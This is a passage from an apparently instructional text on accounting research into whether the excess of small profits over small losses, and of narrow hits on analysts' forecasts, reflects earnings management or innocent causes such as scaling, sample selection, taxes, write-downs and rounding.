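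An interval of $100,000 is too wide for the smallest companies. They also dominate the pooled histogram, because a company worth $7.5 million is far more likely than one worth $2 billion to report a result within $100,000 of zero. The EPS data are just as unbalanced. The quartile with the lowest share prices has about ten times as many firm-years next to zero as the quartile above it, and about 80 times as many as the quartile with the highest.

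An analyst who can choose a different width for each group could keep trying widths until a jump appears, so the reason for the widths matters. Burgstahler and Chuk based theirs partly on auditing practice. Auditors often treat an error of up to about 5% of expected earnings as immaterial. If a company's market value is 10 to 20 times its expected earnings, that is 0.25% to 0.5% of market value, in line with earlier research. Burgstahler and Chuk then used simple multiples of Durtschi and Easton's $100,000 that came close to 0.25% of the median market value in each group. They chose these widths after seeing the result they wanted to overturn, but their rule left little room to search for widths that produce a jump.

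For the smallest companies, the result is inconclusive at either bin width because the distribution peaks in the bin just above zero. The count at a peak is always higher than the average of its neighbours, so the test would show an excess there whatever caused the peak. Burgstahler and Chuk think the spike in the $20,000 bins is too tall to be natural, but they accept that the cautious reading is to draw no conclusion from it.

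Burgstahler and Chuk did the same for EPS, grouping firm-years by share price and using bins of one, two, four and eight cents. The two middle groups have clear jumps. The jump in the highest-priced group is weaker, with the shortage of small losses significant at the 5% level and the surplus of small profits only at the 10% level. The results for the lowest-priced group are again inconclusive. They split that group at a share price of one dollar and found a jump above that price but none below. About a fifth of the companies below a dollar have no revenue, and about a third owe more than they own. This agrees with their theory that companies in financial difficulty manage earnings less, although they looked for the explanation after finding that the group had no clear jump.

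### How much of the jump could share prices explain?

Burgstahler and Chuk also examined how many firm-years Durtschi and Easton's mechanism could account for when earnings are scaled by market value. The bin just above zero holds 762 more firm-years than the bin just below. Just 80 of those come from the lowest quartile of share prices, the only quartile where shares of companies earning one cent cost significantly more than shares of companies losing one cent. Within that quartile, the price gap is significant only for shares under a dollar, which contribute 13 of the 762, or less than 2%.

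That figure is less decisive than it looks, because hardly any company with a $30 share reports EPS within a cent of zero, so a test for a price gap among such companies has few observations. By Burgstahler and Chuk's own reasoning about power, failing to find a gap there is weak evidence that none exists. They report a better comparison in a footnote, where the companies in the two bins beside zero after scaling don't differ significantly in average share price or average market value. The unscaled results are stronger still, because a price gap cannot affect a histogram of earnings in dollars. Three of the four size groups show the jump without scaling, so scaling isn't needed to produce it.

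### Round numbers and the last cent

The EPS histogram has other irregularities that are hard to explain by share prices. Burgstahler and Chuk found jumps at multiples of ten cents. Of the ten multiples from $0.10 to $1.00, seven have a significant shortage just below and nine have a significant surplus at the multiple itself. The jump at $1.00 is especially large. Burgstahler and Chuk point out that Durtschi and Easton acknowledged these jumps in a footnote without explaining them.

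*The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling and sample selection* (Jorgensen, Lee and Rock, 2014) uses years for which the same companies have two EPS figures: the one they reported at the time, and one they published later to conform to a new reporting standard. Neither figure is divided by share price. A manager who wanted an attractive number would have aimed at the figure under the rules then in force.

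They examined three patterns that earlier researchers had noticed:

- At profitable companies, EPS ends in 0 or 5 cents too often and in 9 cents too rarely. Loss-making companies don't have this pattern.
- Decreases of exactly one cent in EPS are rarer than expected.
- At profitable companies, the tenth of a cent, which companies don't report but an analyst can calculate, is too often between 5 and 9, so that EPS rounds up.

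Jorgensen and colleagues concluded that managers' efforts to improve EPS are a plausible cause and that scaling and selection are not. Burgstahler and Chuk cite the study as one of several that found discontinuities in figures managers had a reason to manage, but not in closely related figures they had little reason to manage.

A change of definition could blur any pattern in the recalculated figures, including one that manipulation didn't cause. But it is difficult to think of an innocent reason why only profitable companies would avoid a final 9. The patterns make it more believable that managers adjust earnings to reach a visible mark. The amounts are small, though, often less than a cent per share, and a company that can find another half cent to round up its EPS can't necessarily turn a loss into a profit.

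### Companies missing from the database

The choice of which companies to study can produce a jump. Durtschi and Easton gave the example of studies that use a database of analysts' forecasts, which covers profitable companies better than loss-making ones. Scaling by market value at the start of the year has a similar effect, because it excludes companies that had no share price then, such as one that listed in June.

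Suppose that 300 companies belong in each of the four bins around zero, and a database omits 40% of the loss-makers and 10% of the profitable companies. The bins then contain 180, 180, 270 and 270 companies, and in a sample of 10,000 the standardised differences for the two bins next to zero are −2.6 and 2.3. If the share omitted instead falls gradually, from 40% to 30%, 20% and 10%, the counts are 180, 210, 240 and 270. They rise in a straight line with no jump, even though the database still omits far more loss-makers than profitable companies. Unequal coverage therefore creates a jump only if the chance of being left out changes abruptly at zero, as it might if a researcher studied only companies that had paid income tax.

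Durtschi and Easton reported that requiring a share price removes a larger proportion of losses than of profits, and that the jump weakens when the sample includes companies without prices. In their 2009 article, they also examined a then-recent study and argued that its conclusion came from severe selection effects.

Burgstahler and Chuk answered with an example in which companies with share prices report 75 small losses and 175 small profits, and companies without prices report 125 of each. Adding the companies without prices brings the totals to 200 small losses and 300 small profits, which weakens the jump by reducing the ratio of small profits to small losses from 2.3 to 1.5. Leaving them out removes 62.5% of the small losses but only 41.7% of the small profits. The example reproduces both of Durtschi and Easton's findings, yet nothing about the omitted companies explains why those with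 prices have so few small losses.

Plotting the omitted companies separately helps show whether selection created the jump. If selection alone had made a jump in an otherwise smooth population, the omitted companies would have the opposite jump, because the two histograms must add up to a smooth one. In the example with the 40% and 10% omission rates, the omitted companies number 120, 120, 30 and 30, dropping steeply at zero. If their histogram is smooth, as in Burgstahler and Chuk's example, putting them back only dilutes a jump that exists among the others.

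Burgstahler and Chuk grouped companies by the previous year's sales instead of market value so that they could include nearly 36,000 firm-years with no starting price. In the three groups with higher sales, the jump in unscaled earnings is highly significant with or without the companies that lack prices. Those companies are mostly in the group with the lowest sales, where there is no clear jump. Selection therefore doesn't account for the jump among larger companies, though it may well have distorted particular studies, as Durtschi and Easton say. Burgstahler and Chuk add that the jump in annual earnings disappeared after SOX, while researchers' scaling and selection stayed the same.

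### Taxes and write-downs

None of this rules out a cause within the accounts. Beaver, McNichols and Nelson corrected the variance formula for the standardised difference, and in the same paper they argued that income taxes and special items affect profitable and loss-making companies differently. Special items are unusual gains and costs, such as a factory write-down or redundancy costs. They concluded that taxes move profits towards zero and negative special items move losses away from it. In their view, both effects contribute to the jump, but earnings management could still explain the rest.

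To see the size of the tax effect, suppose there are 200 companies for every $100,000 of pre-tax result, on both sides of zero. Profitable companies pay 35%, the main US federal rate for most of the period these researchers studied. A pre-tax profit of $154,000 becomes about $100,000 after tax, so all pre-tax profits below $154,000 now fall in the first $100,000 bin above zero, and the count there rises from 200 to 308. If loss-makers could book a tax credit at the same rate, their losses would shrink in proportion and the first bin below zero would rise to 308 too. Without the credit, that count stays at 200, and many loss-makers can't book one because accounting rules let a company count the future tax benefit of a loss only if it will probably earn enough profit to use it.

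The true effect should be smaller. Some companies with losses record the benefit, and a company that has just returned to profit may owe little tax because of its earlier losses.

Write-downs produce a different shape. In an example that again starts with 200 companies in each bin, a quarter of the loss-makers write down assets by the width of one bin, and no profitable company does. The bin just below zero loses 50 companies and gains none, while every bin further down loses 50 and gains 50 from the bin above. The counts become 200, 150, 200 and 200, with a gap just below zero, where earnings management would also leave one. With the 35% tax as well, the counts are 200, 150, 308 and 308, so small profits are about twice as common as small losses even though no manager was trying to reach zero.

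Analysts can rule out taxes fairly easily by plotting pre-tax income. Income tax at an ordinary rate shrinks a profit without turning it into a loss, so a jump caused only by taxes should disappear from this plot, while a jump that managers made by delaying costs or bringing revenue forward should remain. The test is less reliable if managers reached their target by adjusting the tax charge itself, since that adjustment wouldn't appear in pre-tax income.

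Special items are harder to interpret, because write-downs may be honest or strategic. US accounting rules treat a loss, combined with a history of losses, as a sign that the company should check whether its assets are still worth their book value. A careful accountant would therefore expect more write-downs at loss-making companies. But a manager who is going to report a loss anyway may take every unpleasant charge at once, which makes next year's profit easier to reach. Accountants call this form of earnings management a big bath. If removing special items closes the gap below zero, an analyst knows that those items produced it, but she still needs to find out whether the write-downs were due that year.

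### Honest managers who abandon failing projects

The case for earnings management rests on the premise that the distribution of profits would be smooth around zero if nobody cared about zero. Hemmer and Labro (2019), in *Management by the Numbers*, challenge that premise with a mathematical model. The managers in the model try only to maximise the company's value, and they report every result truthfully.

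A company in the model runs a project over many short periods, each of which brings a gain or a loss. A project chosen at random is worth nothing on average. The manager knows how good the available projects are overall, but can't tell a good one from a bad one before trying it. She watches the internal accounts, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence), and changes strategy when an alternative looks better. The change doesn't always succeed, since a company can't fully undo an earlier strategy. The published accounts simply add up the results of the short periods.

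A much cruder version shows how a gap can arise. Each of 1,000 companies starts a three-period year with a project, and half the projects are good. In each period, a good project has a 90% chance of gaining $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $1 million. A bad project has the reverse odds. A manager whose project loses money in the first period may replace it with a new one, which also has an even chance of being good.

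| Profit for the year | −$3 million | −$1 million | $1 million | $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers never change project | 365 | 135 | 135 | 365 |
| Managers may change after the first period | 205 | 135 | 295 | 365 |
| Managers may change after the first and second periods | 125 | 215 | 295 | 365 |

Nine in ten projects that lose money in the first period are bad, and keeping the losing projects would usually mean two more losses. Replacing them moves 160 companies from a loss of $3 million to a profit of $1 million. These companies skip the small-loss bin because a new project tends to do well in both remaining periods or badly in both. Small profits become more than twice as common as small losses, and small losses are rarer than the results on either side. All the companies report their earnings truthfully, and every decision to switch projects was good for the shareholders.

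This result is fragile. In the last row, managers have another chance to change course, so they limit more of the heavy losses, small losses become more common, and the gap closes. Hemmer and Labro likewise say only that their distribution may have a kink at zero and look like the histograms that Burgstahler and Dichev published. They also derive other familiar patterns from the same assumptions, including that losses don't last as long as profits, because managers abandon whatever is causing the losses.

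Hemmer and Labro accept that manipulation can contribute to the patterns, but they argue that the patterns are also consistent with truthful reporting, so a jump at zero is not enough to establish manipulation. Their argument reaches Durtschi and Easton's conclusion about evidence by a different route, and Burgstahler and Chuk's tests do not refute it. In the model, zero matters for a business reason, because the manager takes a loss as a sign that her project is probably bad. No change of scaling or sample would remove such a jump. But a theoretical model can't establish how many real companies drop projects at the right moment, or how much of the actual jump they cause.

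Abandoning bad projects also should not produce jumps at multiples of ten cents, because managers have no reason to discover that a project is failing at EPS of $0.29 in particular. The improvement from abandoning a project should also appear in sales and costs and should last, whereas a gain made by underestimating bad debts would reverse. But the accounts may not show why a manager closed a research project in December. If the research was failing, she resembles the managers in the model. If it was promising and she closed it because she needed the money to report a profit, this was real activities management.

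Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, say that accounting researchers still largely disagree about how to interpret the evidence on earnings management. They find signs of earnings management in their own tests, but note that nobody has strongly linked the jump to discretionary accruals, which are the accruals that a statistical model of normal accounting can't explain. They also cite Ball, another researcher, who doubts that academics using published figures can detect widespread distortion when auditors, who know far more about each company, apparently can't. This objection is weaker for lawful choices that an auditor would accept, since an auditor has no reason to stop them.

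### A checklist for the innocent explanations

Several of these causes can operate together, so an analyst should measure how much the jump shrinks at each step, not just whether it remains significant. The jump can also lose significance because the test has become less powerful.

| Explanation | What to examine | Result that supports it | Result that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Net income in dollars, within size groups, with bins matched to company size | The jump shrinks to almost nothing in samples large enough to detect it, and companies with small losses have much cheaper shares | The jump remains in dollars |
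| Selection | The omitted companies, alone and added to the rest | The omitted companies are unusually numerous just below zero, and the combined histogram is smooth | The omitted companies have no opposite jump, and the jump among the others is merely diluted |
| Taxes | Income before tax | The jump disappears before tax, and managers did not adjust the tax charge to reach the target | The jump is about as large before tax |
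| Special items | Earnings before special items, and the reasons for the write-downs | The gap below zero closes, and the write-downs were due whatever result the company expected | The gap remains, or managers saved up write-downs for years that were already lost |
| Abandoned projects | What companies just above zero changed, and their results in later years | They closed failing projects, and sales, costs and cash flow improved for good | The profit came from accounting choices that later reversed, or from cutting projects worth keeping |

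## Comparing earnings with and without a reason to reach the target

Researchers who rule out innocent explanations one at a time may always miss one. A stronger check is to compare the reported earnings figure with a second one that the same companies produce in much the same way, but that nobody had a reason to raise past the threshold. Scaling, selection and ordinary business fluctuations should affect both figures alike. If the jump appears only in the figure that managers cared about, the motive is the most likely cause. Jorgensen and colleagues made this comparison using EPS recalculated under a later accounting standard. Other researchers have used the calendar, corrected accounts and a change in the law.

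### Twelve months that end in the wrong month

If a company reports every quarter and its fiscal year ends in December, outsiders can add up four quarters in a row to find its profit for the twelve months to March, June or September. These placebo periods are as long as a fiscal year and come from the same accounts, but few people ask whether the company made a profit over them.

Suppose a company is heading for a loss of $50,000 in 2025, and its manager books $60,000 of January's profit in December.

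| Thousands of dollars | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | −300 | −300 |
| April–June 2025 | 100 | 100 |
| July–September 2025 | −200 | −200 |
| October–December 2025 | 350 | 410 |
| January–March 2026 | 150 | 90 |
| **Year to December 2025** | **−50** | **10** |
| **Year to March 2026** | **400** | **400** |

The year to March 2026 contains both the borrowed profit and its repayment, so the total is $400,000 with or without the borrowing. Even if the repayment came later, the manager chose $60,000 to put the year to December just above zero, and the same sum would do that for another twelve-month period only by luck.

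Jacob and Jorgensen (2007), in *Earnings management and accounting income aggregation*, compared earnings over fiscal years with earnings over three other twelve-month periods. They found the jumps that Burgstahler and Dichev had reported in fiscal-year earnings, at zero and at the previous year's profit. They concluded from the histograms for the other periods that earnings management was responsible for the jumps.

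Durtschi and Easton disagreed, and in their 2009 article they attributed this conclusion to severe selection effects in the sample. Using the same companies in both histograms doesn't remove that risk if a company's inclusion depends on its fiscal-year result. The database that omits 40% of loss-makers and 10% of profitable companies would again produce a step at zero in the fiscal-year histogram. But companies with earnings close to zero over the twelve months to March would include both fiscal-year profit-makers and loss-makers, in similar proportions on both sides of zero. The March histogram would therefore stay smooth, and the contrast between the two would look just like earnings management.

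Taxes and write-downs could also produce a jump in fiscal years alone without any manipulation, because a company's tax charge depends on its result for the fiscal year and accountants often review asset values at the year end. Comparing earnings before tax and special items would be safer. The comparison could also understate manipulation, because some loan contracts set conditions on earnings over any four consecutive quarters, which gives a few managers a reason to care about the placebo periods too.

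### Taking the misstatements out again

Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler (2013), in *Discontinuities and earnings management*, studied companies that had settled securities class actions (lawsuits brought on behalf of many investors) and had restated their earnings for the period of the alleged accounting violations. Every report in the sample therefore has two earnings figures, the one the company first published and the one it published after removing the misstatement.

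The histogram of original figures jumps at the analysts' forecast and at the previous year's profit, and both jumps are gone in the restated figures. The jump at zero profit shrinks but does not disappear. Both histograms cover the same companies, so sample selection can't explain the difference. Donelson and his co-authors describe this as the first direct evidence of a link between earnings discontinuities and deliberate manipulation.

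A restatement corrects only what broke the accounting rules. It leaves the lenient but permissible provision in place, and it cannot undo the owner's decision to postpone an overhaul. The jump that remains at zero could therefore come from lawful earnings management, but it could equally come from taxes, write-downs or abandoned projects. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

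Revising earnings figures can smooth out bunching that manipulation did not cause, as can the recalculation of EPS that Jorgensen and colleagues used. If 100 companies matched the forecast exactly without aiming for it, and each later revised its EPS by a random amount of up to five cents in either direction, the bunching would disappear. It would be more informative to count the companies that had just reached the target but would have missed it on the restated figures. That number is probably large, because most restatements that follow a fraud reduce profit, but an analyst who repeats the exercise should report it.

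Companies that settle lawsuits are also unusual. Lawyers may look hardest at companies that only just met a forecast and then disappointed investors, so the sample may contain a larger share of companies straining to reach a threshold than the market as a whole. The study is good evidence that improper accounting can produce a jump, but much weaker evidence about how much of the jump among ordinary companies comes from improper accounting.

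### Before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) made it riskier for managers to manipulate earnings to report a profit, but left their reasons for wanting one in place. Chief executives and chief financial officers had to certify their companies' accounts, with severe penalties for misstatements. Managers had to assess internal controls every year, and a new board supervised the auditors. If manipulation had been causing the jump in the earnings distribution at zero, the jump should have shrunk after SOX.

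In *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015) found that the distribution of annual earnings jumped at zero in every year but one from 1976 to 2002, and in no year from 2003 to 2012. They also found that neither the jump nor its disappearance depended on the best-known explanations other than manipulation.

Two of their other results qualify the main finding. The jumps in earnings changes and at analysts' forecasts weakened after SOX but did not disappear. The jump at zero persisted among companies that had made a profit for at least three years running. Burgstahler and Dichev had argued that such companies have more reason to avoid a loss, so this is what one would expect if managers still responded to the threshold when enough was at stake.

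The argument that SOX was responsible depends on timing, but several things happened around that time. Gilliam and colleagues mention the collapse of Enron in 2001, and both registration with the new audit board and a settlement over investment research in 2003. A scandal that frightened managers and auditors could have had the same effect without a new law.

### Internet companies and a slower decline

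Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, suggest that part of the sudden change was an illusion. In the late 1990s many companies with almost no revenue listed their shares. They were bound to make losses, but investors valued them so highly that the losses were tiny relative to market value. A $10 million loss at a company with a market value of $2.5 billion is 0.4% of that value, which puts the company in the smallest loss bin. Enough such companies will fill the gap below zero even if all other companies manage earnings exactly as before.

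The sample covers 161,072 US firm-years from 1987 to 2019. The share of companies with sales below $2 million rose from 6.9% in 1995 to 15.7% in 2003. Not all of these were internet companies; many were developing drugs. With every company included and a fairly wide bin, Chardonnens and colleagues reproduce the earlier finding of a large jump until 2002 and none from 2003. When they leave out the companies with hardly any sales, the jump shrinks more gradually.

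They measure the jump by the share of small losses missing relative to a smooth curve fitted to the histogram. This share is better for comparing years than the standardised difference, which grows with the sample size even if managers' behaviour stays the same. The table averages their yearly figures for companies with sales above $2 million.

| Years | Missing losses of up to 0.5% of market value | Missing losses of up to 1.5% of market value |
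|---|---|---|
| 1987–1994 | 52% | 32% |
| 1995–1998 | 37% | 22% |
| 1999–2002 | 26% | 16% |
| 2003–2006 | 11% | 8% |
| 2007–2012 | 19% | 9% |
| 2013–2019 | 8% | 7% |

In the wider bins, the shortage had already halved before SOX could have had much effect, so SOX can't have caused that part of the decline. The shortage halved again afterwards, and SOX may have contributed to that. Chardonnens and colleagues argue that a causal effect would require a sharp drop in 2002, and that there wasn't one. This seems slightly too strong, because the share missing fell from 23% in 2002 to nothing in 2003, the largest one-year drop in the series. But it was back at 11% in 2004, and it had risen by even more in 1991, so a single year's change is weak evidence either way.

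The jump also may not have disappeared completely. In the wider bins, the standardised difference for small losses is below −1.96 in every year up to 2002 and in six of the 17 years after that.

### Other American explanations

Chardonnens and colleagues say they cannot determine what caused the gradual decline, but they think a change in the rules of the New York Stock Exchange is a plausible cause. Before 1995, positive income was an important requirement for keeping a listing, so companies had good reason to report a profit. From 1995 losses no longer mattered if revenue, market value and cash flow were high enough, and in 1999 the exchange relaxed the rule further. This comes closer than SOX to the comparison the analyst wants, because it removed a motive instead of discouraging companies from acting on it. The dates of the rule changes also fit the table. A natural next step, which the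 researchers did not take, would be to check whether the jump shrank sooner on this exchange than on others whose rules didn't change.

Kerstein and Rai (2018) point to bulletins that the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, issued before SOX. One from August 1999 addressed the habit of treating errors of less than 5% as immaterial, and warned that a smaller misstatement can still be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts. This made it much harder for managers to excuse a small misstatement that lifted earnings above zero. The bulletin could help explain a decline in the shortage of small losses between 1999 and 2002, but the shortage had already been shrinking for several years by then.

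Borrowing is another possible cause of the jump in earnings at zero. *Evidence that financing decisions contribute to the zero-earnings discontinuity* reports that the amount of debt companies issued also jumped at zero earnings, and that the two jumps disappeared at about the same time. Interest is a cost, so the amount a company borrows can determine whether it makes a profit or a loss. The paper concludes that debt contributed to the earnings jump while it lasted. The influence could also run the other way, because a company that has managed its earnings to reach a profit may find it easier to borrow.

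### Europe and Japan

Other countries provide a partial control, because a change in worldwide business conditions should have affected them too. Many of them later passed weaker versions of SOX.

Chardonnens and Wallmeier (2024), in *Kinked accounting*, compared 50,625 European firm-years with 65,052 American ones from 1988 to 2019, scaling earnings by total assets and again leaving out companies with very low sales. The jump declined in the US and had disappeared by about 2007, but it persisted in Europe. On average, 28.1% of the expected European losses of up to 1.5% of assets were missing, and that share did not change noticeably when EU audit reforms took effect in 2008 and 2016. Matching European and American companies by industry and market value made little difference.

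A cause that operated equally everywhere is therefore unlikely to explain the American decline, but we can't tell from this result which American cause was responsible. The EU reforms strengthened the supervision of auditors, but had no equivalent of the American rules on internal controls and executives' personal accountability. If those rules were the effective part of SOX, the US would have looked like Europe without them. Chardonnens and Wallmeier also consider whether European managers have stronger reasons to avoid losses. The jump was about twice as large in continental countries with codified law as in the US and the UK, and larger in countries where surveys find people uncomfortable with uncertainty.

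They also tested SOX directly, with a regression that allowed the American jump to follow a steady trend and to shift in 2003. The shift was not significant. But with only one observation a year, a trend and a permanent shift are hard to tell apart, so the regression could easily miss a real effect.

Japan introduced J-SOX, its version of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for fiscal years starting in April 2008. Enomoto and Yamaguchi (2017) examined 28,804 firm-years from 2000 to 2013 in *Discontinuities in earnings and earnings change distributions after J-SOX implementation*.

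| Standardised difference | 2000–2008 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Small losses | −11.70 | −8.93 |
| Small profits | 6.33 | 4.01 |
| Small decreases in earnings | −2.71 | 0.02 |
| Small increases in earnings | 5.78 | 1.25 |

There is no sign that Japanese companies became more willing to report small losses. The statistic for small losses went from −11.70 in the earlier period to −8.93 in the later one, but the earlier period has nine years of data and the later one has five. With roughly the same number of companies each year and an unchanged jump at zero profit, the smaller sample alone would have moved the statistic to about −8.7. Enomoto and Yamaguchi also computed the statistic for each year separately and found no significant reduction.

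The jump in earnings changes shrank by much more than the sample size can explain. Before J-SOX, it came mainly from companies with at least three straight years of rising profits, and afterwards it was insignificant even among them. The reform coincided with the financial crisis, which ended many of those streaks and may have made a fall in profit easier to excuse. Enomoto and Yamaguchi got similar results when they excluded the fiscal year ending in March 2009, but leaving out one year can't remove every effect of the crisis.

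They offer two reasons why the jump at zero survived. First, J-SOX was designed to be cheap, and auditors need only check the manager's assessment of internal controls, whereas American auditors must form an opinion on the controls themselves. Second, Japanese companies may have more to gain from a small profit, because they depend more on banks and their tax accounts follow their published accounts more closely.

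### Quarterly accounts, which nobody has to audit

SOX applied to both quarterly and annual reports, but US companies don't have to get their quarterly accounts audited. If SOX worked because of auditors, the jump should have lasted longer in quarterly earnings. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings*, published online in the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance* in April 2025, tests this on 829,664 quarterly and 222,611 annual results of US listed companies from 1980 to 2020. It measures earnings as a share of total assets and uses quarterly bins a quarter as wide as the annual ones.

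| Standardised difference, quarterly earnings | Before SOX | After SOX |
|---|---|---|
| Small losses | −32.9 | −9.7 |
| Small profits | 28.4 | 11.1 |
| Small decreases from the same quarter a year earlier | −13.8 | −2.8 |
| Small increases from the same quarter a year earlier | 20.0 | 7.3 |

The quarterly jump became much smaller but remained highly significant. After adjusting for the larger number of quarterly reports, the study finds that the quarterly jump declined less than the annual one. This agrees with the theory about auditors, but the difference between the two declines is no longer statistically significant when special items are excluded.

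The study also reports that the quarterly statistics are generally at least twice as large as the annual ones, before and after SOX, and infers that managers have more freedom in unaudited accounts. Sample size explains most of the difference. The quarterly sample is 3.7 times as large, so a jump of the same relative size would produce a statistic about 1.9 times as large.

When each year is tested separately, the jump in quarterly earnings at zero lasts until 2013 and then disappears. Quarterly accounts still don't need an audit, so the lack of one can't explain both why the jump lasted and why it ended. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* lists three possible reasons for the disappearance, without favoring any of them: a delayed effect of SOX, stricter supervision after the financial crisis, and a loss of investor interest in the zero threshold.

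The annual results are less clear-cut than the study's summary suggests. Its density estimates match Gilliam and colleagues' finding of no jump in annual earnings after SOX. But its histogram still shows a fainter dip below zero, and the study describes its findings as inconsistent with theirs before turning to the tests for single years. One possible reason is that a combined sample can reveal a jump too small to detect in any one year. Eighteen years that each produce a statistic of −1, which is not significant, would together produce about −4.2. Gilliam and colleagues could then be right that no single year shows a jump, even though a small one was present throughout.

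### What a vanished jump can mean

Part of the decline in the jump at zero may well have occurred because fewer managers now manipulate earnings, but the histogram would look the same if managers had only changed their target. As investors paid less attention to zero and more to analysts' forecasts, managers would have had less reason to avoid a small loss and more reason to avoid falling short of the forecast. This is a serious possibility because the jump at analysts' forecasts outlasted the one at zero.

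A change of method is a less complete explanation. Enomoto and Yamaguchi cite research by Cohen and colleagues (2008), who found that earnings management through accruals declined after SOX while real activities management increased. The executives surveyed by Graham and colleagues in late 2003 also said they preferred real activities management to accruals. However, a company that reaches a small profit by cutting research still lands just above zero, so switching methods would not flatten the histogram, though it might blur it. A manager can adjust a provision after the year has ended, when she knows almost exactly how much she needs, but she has to cancel an advertising campaign months earlier. If she cuts extra to be safe, she'll end up well above zero, and companies like hers will be spread over many bins.

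Makarem, Hussainey and Zalata (2018), in *Earnings management in the aftermath of the zero-earnings discontinuity disappearance*, also explain how earnings management could have contributed to the discontinuity's disappearance. An auditor or regulator should therefore not conclude from a smooth histogram that earnings are free of manipulation.

A change in the mix of companies is easier to check, because an analyst can exclude the effect of new listings and bankruptcies by following the same companies through the whole period. Chardonnens and colleagues found the same gradual decline when they kept only companies that were in the sample in 2002. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* repeated its tests on companies that filed accounts in all of 2000, 2001, 2003 and 2004, with almost no change in the results. New companies with no sales made the decline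 look more sudden than it was, but established companies also became more willing to report small losses.

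## Testing for earnings fitted to analysts' forecasts

A manager who wants to report a profit has to lift earnings above zero, but one who wants to meet the analysts' forecast can lower the forecast instead. She might tell analysts in November that the quarter looks weak, wait for them to cut their figures, and then report the profit she had always expected. Her company would meet the forecast even though its accounts were accurate. Forecasts also change from week to week, and analysts may define earnings differently from the accounts, so researchers have to establish what the threshold was before counting the companies that reached it.

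### Choosing the consensus and its date

Most researchers take forecasts from I/B/E/S, a commercial database. The consensus is the mean or median of the outstanding forecasts, some of which may be months old. Suppose three analysts forecast EPS of $0.50, $0.52 and $0.54 at the start of a quarter. The second later cuts her forecast to $0.50, the first then cuts his to $0.49, and the third does nothing. If the company reports $0.50, it meets the median forecast but misses the mean of $0.51 by a cent.

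| Threshold | Forecast | Earnings surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus at the start of the quarter | $0.52 | −2 cents |
| Final mean | $0.51 | −1 cent |
| Final median | $0.50 | 0 |
| Most recent single forecast | $0.49 | +1 cent |

Whether a company missed, met or beat the forecast can depend on which forecast the researcher uses, so the researcher should choose one before looking at the histogram. Managers presumably aim at the forecast investors will compare with the result, which is the one current just before the announcement. *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World* (Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, 2007) uses the last forecast made at least three days before the company reports. *Living up to Analyst Expectations* (Shore, 2023) uses the last consensus forecast before the end of the financial year, which has the advantage that managers could see it before they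 closed the books.

Early forecasts are also worth keeping, because the change from the first forecast to the last shows whether analysts lowered their expectations. Lahr (2014), in *An improved test for earnings management using kernel density estimation*, measured earnings surprises at five dates, from nine months before the announcement to the month of the announcement.

### Matching the earnings figure and the number of shares

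In the first quarter of its 2019 fiscal year, the drug distributor McKesson reported a GAAP loss of $0.69 per share and adjusted earnings of $2.90 per share. Strategic Finance, an accountants' magazine, gives this example and says that about 90% of companies now publish adjusted figures. If analysts had forecast adjusted earnings of $2.90, a researcher who subtracted that forecast from the GAAP figure would record a miss of $3.59, even though McKesson had met the forecast exactly.

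One remedy is to use the "actual" figure in the forecast database, which the provider has tried to calculate on the same basis as the analysts' forecasts. Shore cites research that found those figures unreliable, and instead takes earnings from a database of company accounts and removes extraordinary and special items. Either method can give the wrong surprise for a particular company. Calculating the surprise both ways helps identify companies that meet the forecast only after leaving out an unusual cost, and that may have met it by choosing what to leave out.

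Share splits cause a different error. When a company replaces each share with four, databases divide its earlier EPS figures by four to make them comparable with later ones. Suppose analysts forecast $0.53 and the company reported $0.51, a miss of two cents. After the split, these figures become $0.1325 and $0.1275. If the database rounds to the cent, both become $0.13, and the miss looks like an exact hit. Companies usually split their shares after the price has risen, so these false hits tend to occur at companies that later did well.

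Storing more decimal places reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Lahr's example, EPS is $1.16 before a 12-for-1 split. The database stores $0.0967, and multiplying this by 12 gives $1.1604, so a perfect forecast appears to be wrong by 0.04 cents. Errors like this probably caused a spike of tiny surprises around zero in Lahr's data.

Using the figures as originally published is safer. The researcher then adjusts only for splits between the forecast and the announcement. For example, if a company doubled its shares before reporting earnings of $0.60 per share, the researcher would halve an earlier forecast of $1.20. I/B/E/S records splits once a month, so the researcher still needs to check results close to a split by hand.

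### The pile at exactly zero

Even with the right figures, rounding to whole cents distorts the distribution of earnings surprises. A company with a million shares that earns $90,000 against a forecast of $91,000 has missed by a tenth of a cent per share, but both figures round to $0.09, so the surprise is recorded as zero. Dividing surprises by the share price leaves these zeros in a spike at zero, and dropping them leaves a hole there.

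Lahr tried to undo the rounding by randomly shifting each surprise by up to half a cent in either direction. Using his own density test on US data for 1986–2010, he found no jump in surprises measured within three months of the announcement. The standardised difference still showed one at nearly every date. Lahr argues that this is because it compares the data with an unsuitable smooth curve, and concludes that rounding can explain the jumps earlier researchers found.

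Lahr's correction also hides some of the manipulation it should detect. If managers raise earnings from one cent below the forecast to exactly the forecast, the random amounts put half of those companies just below zero and half just above, so the two sides match however many companies' earnings were raised. The jump remains in the data, but half a cent below zero, and dividing by different share prices blurs it. Lahr accepts that managers might still be adjusting earnings within half a cent of the forecast.

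A simpler approach is to leave the surprises in cents, group companies with similar share prices, and compare those that missed the forecast by one cent with those that beat it by one cent. Rounding should affect both equally. Accurate forecasting should too, since it makes exact hits common but doesn't make narrow misses rarer than narrow beats.

### Raised earnings, lowered forecasts and cautious analysts

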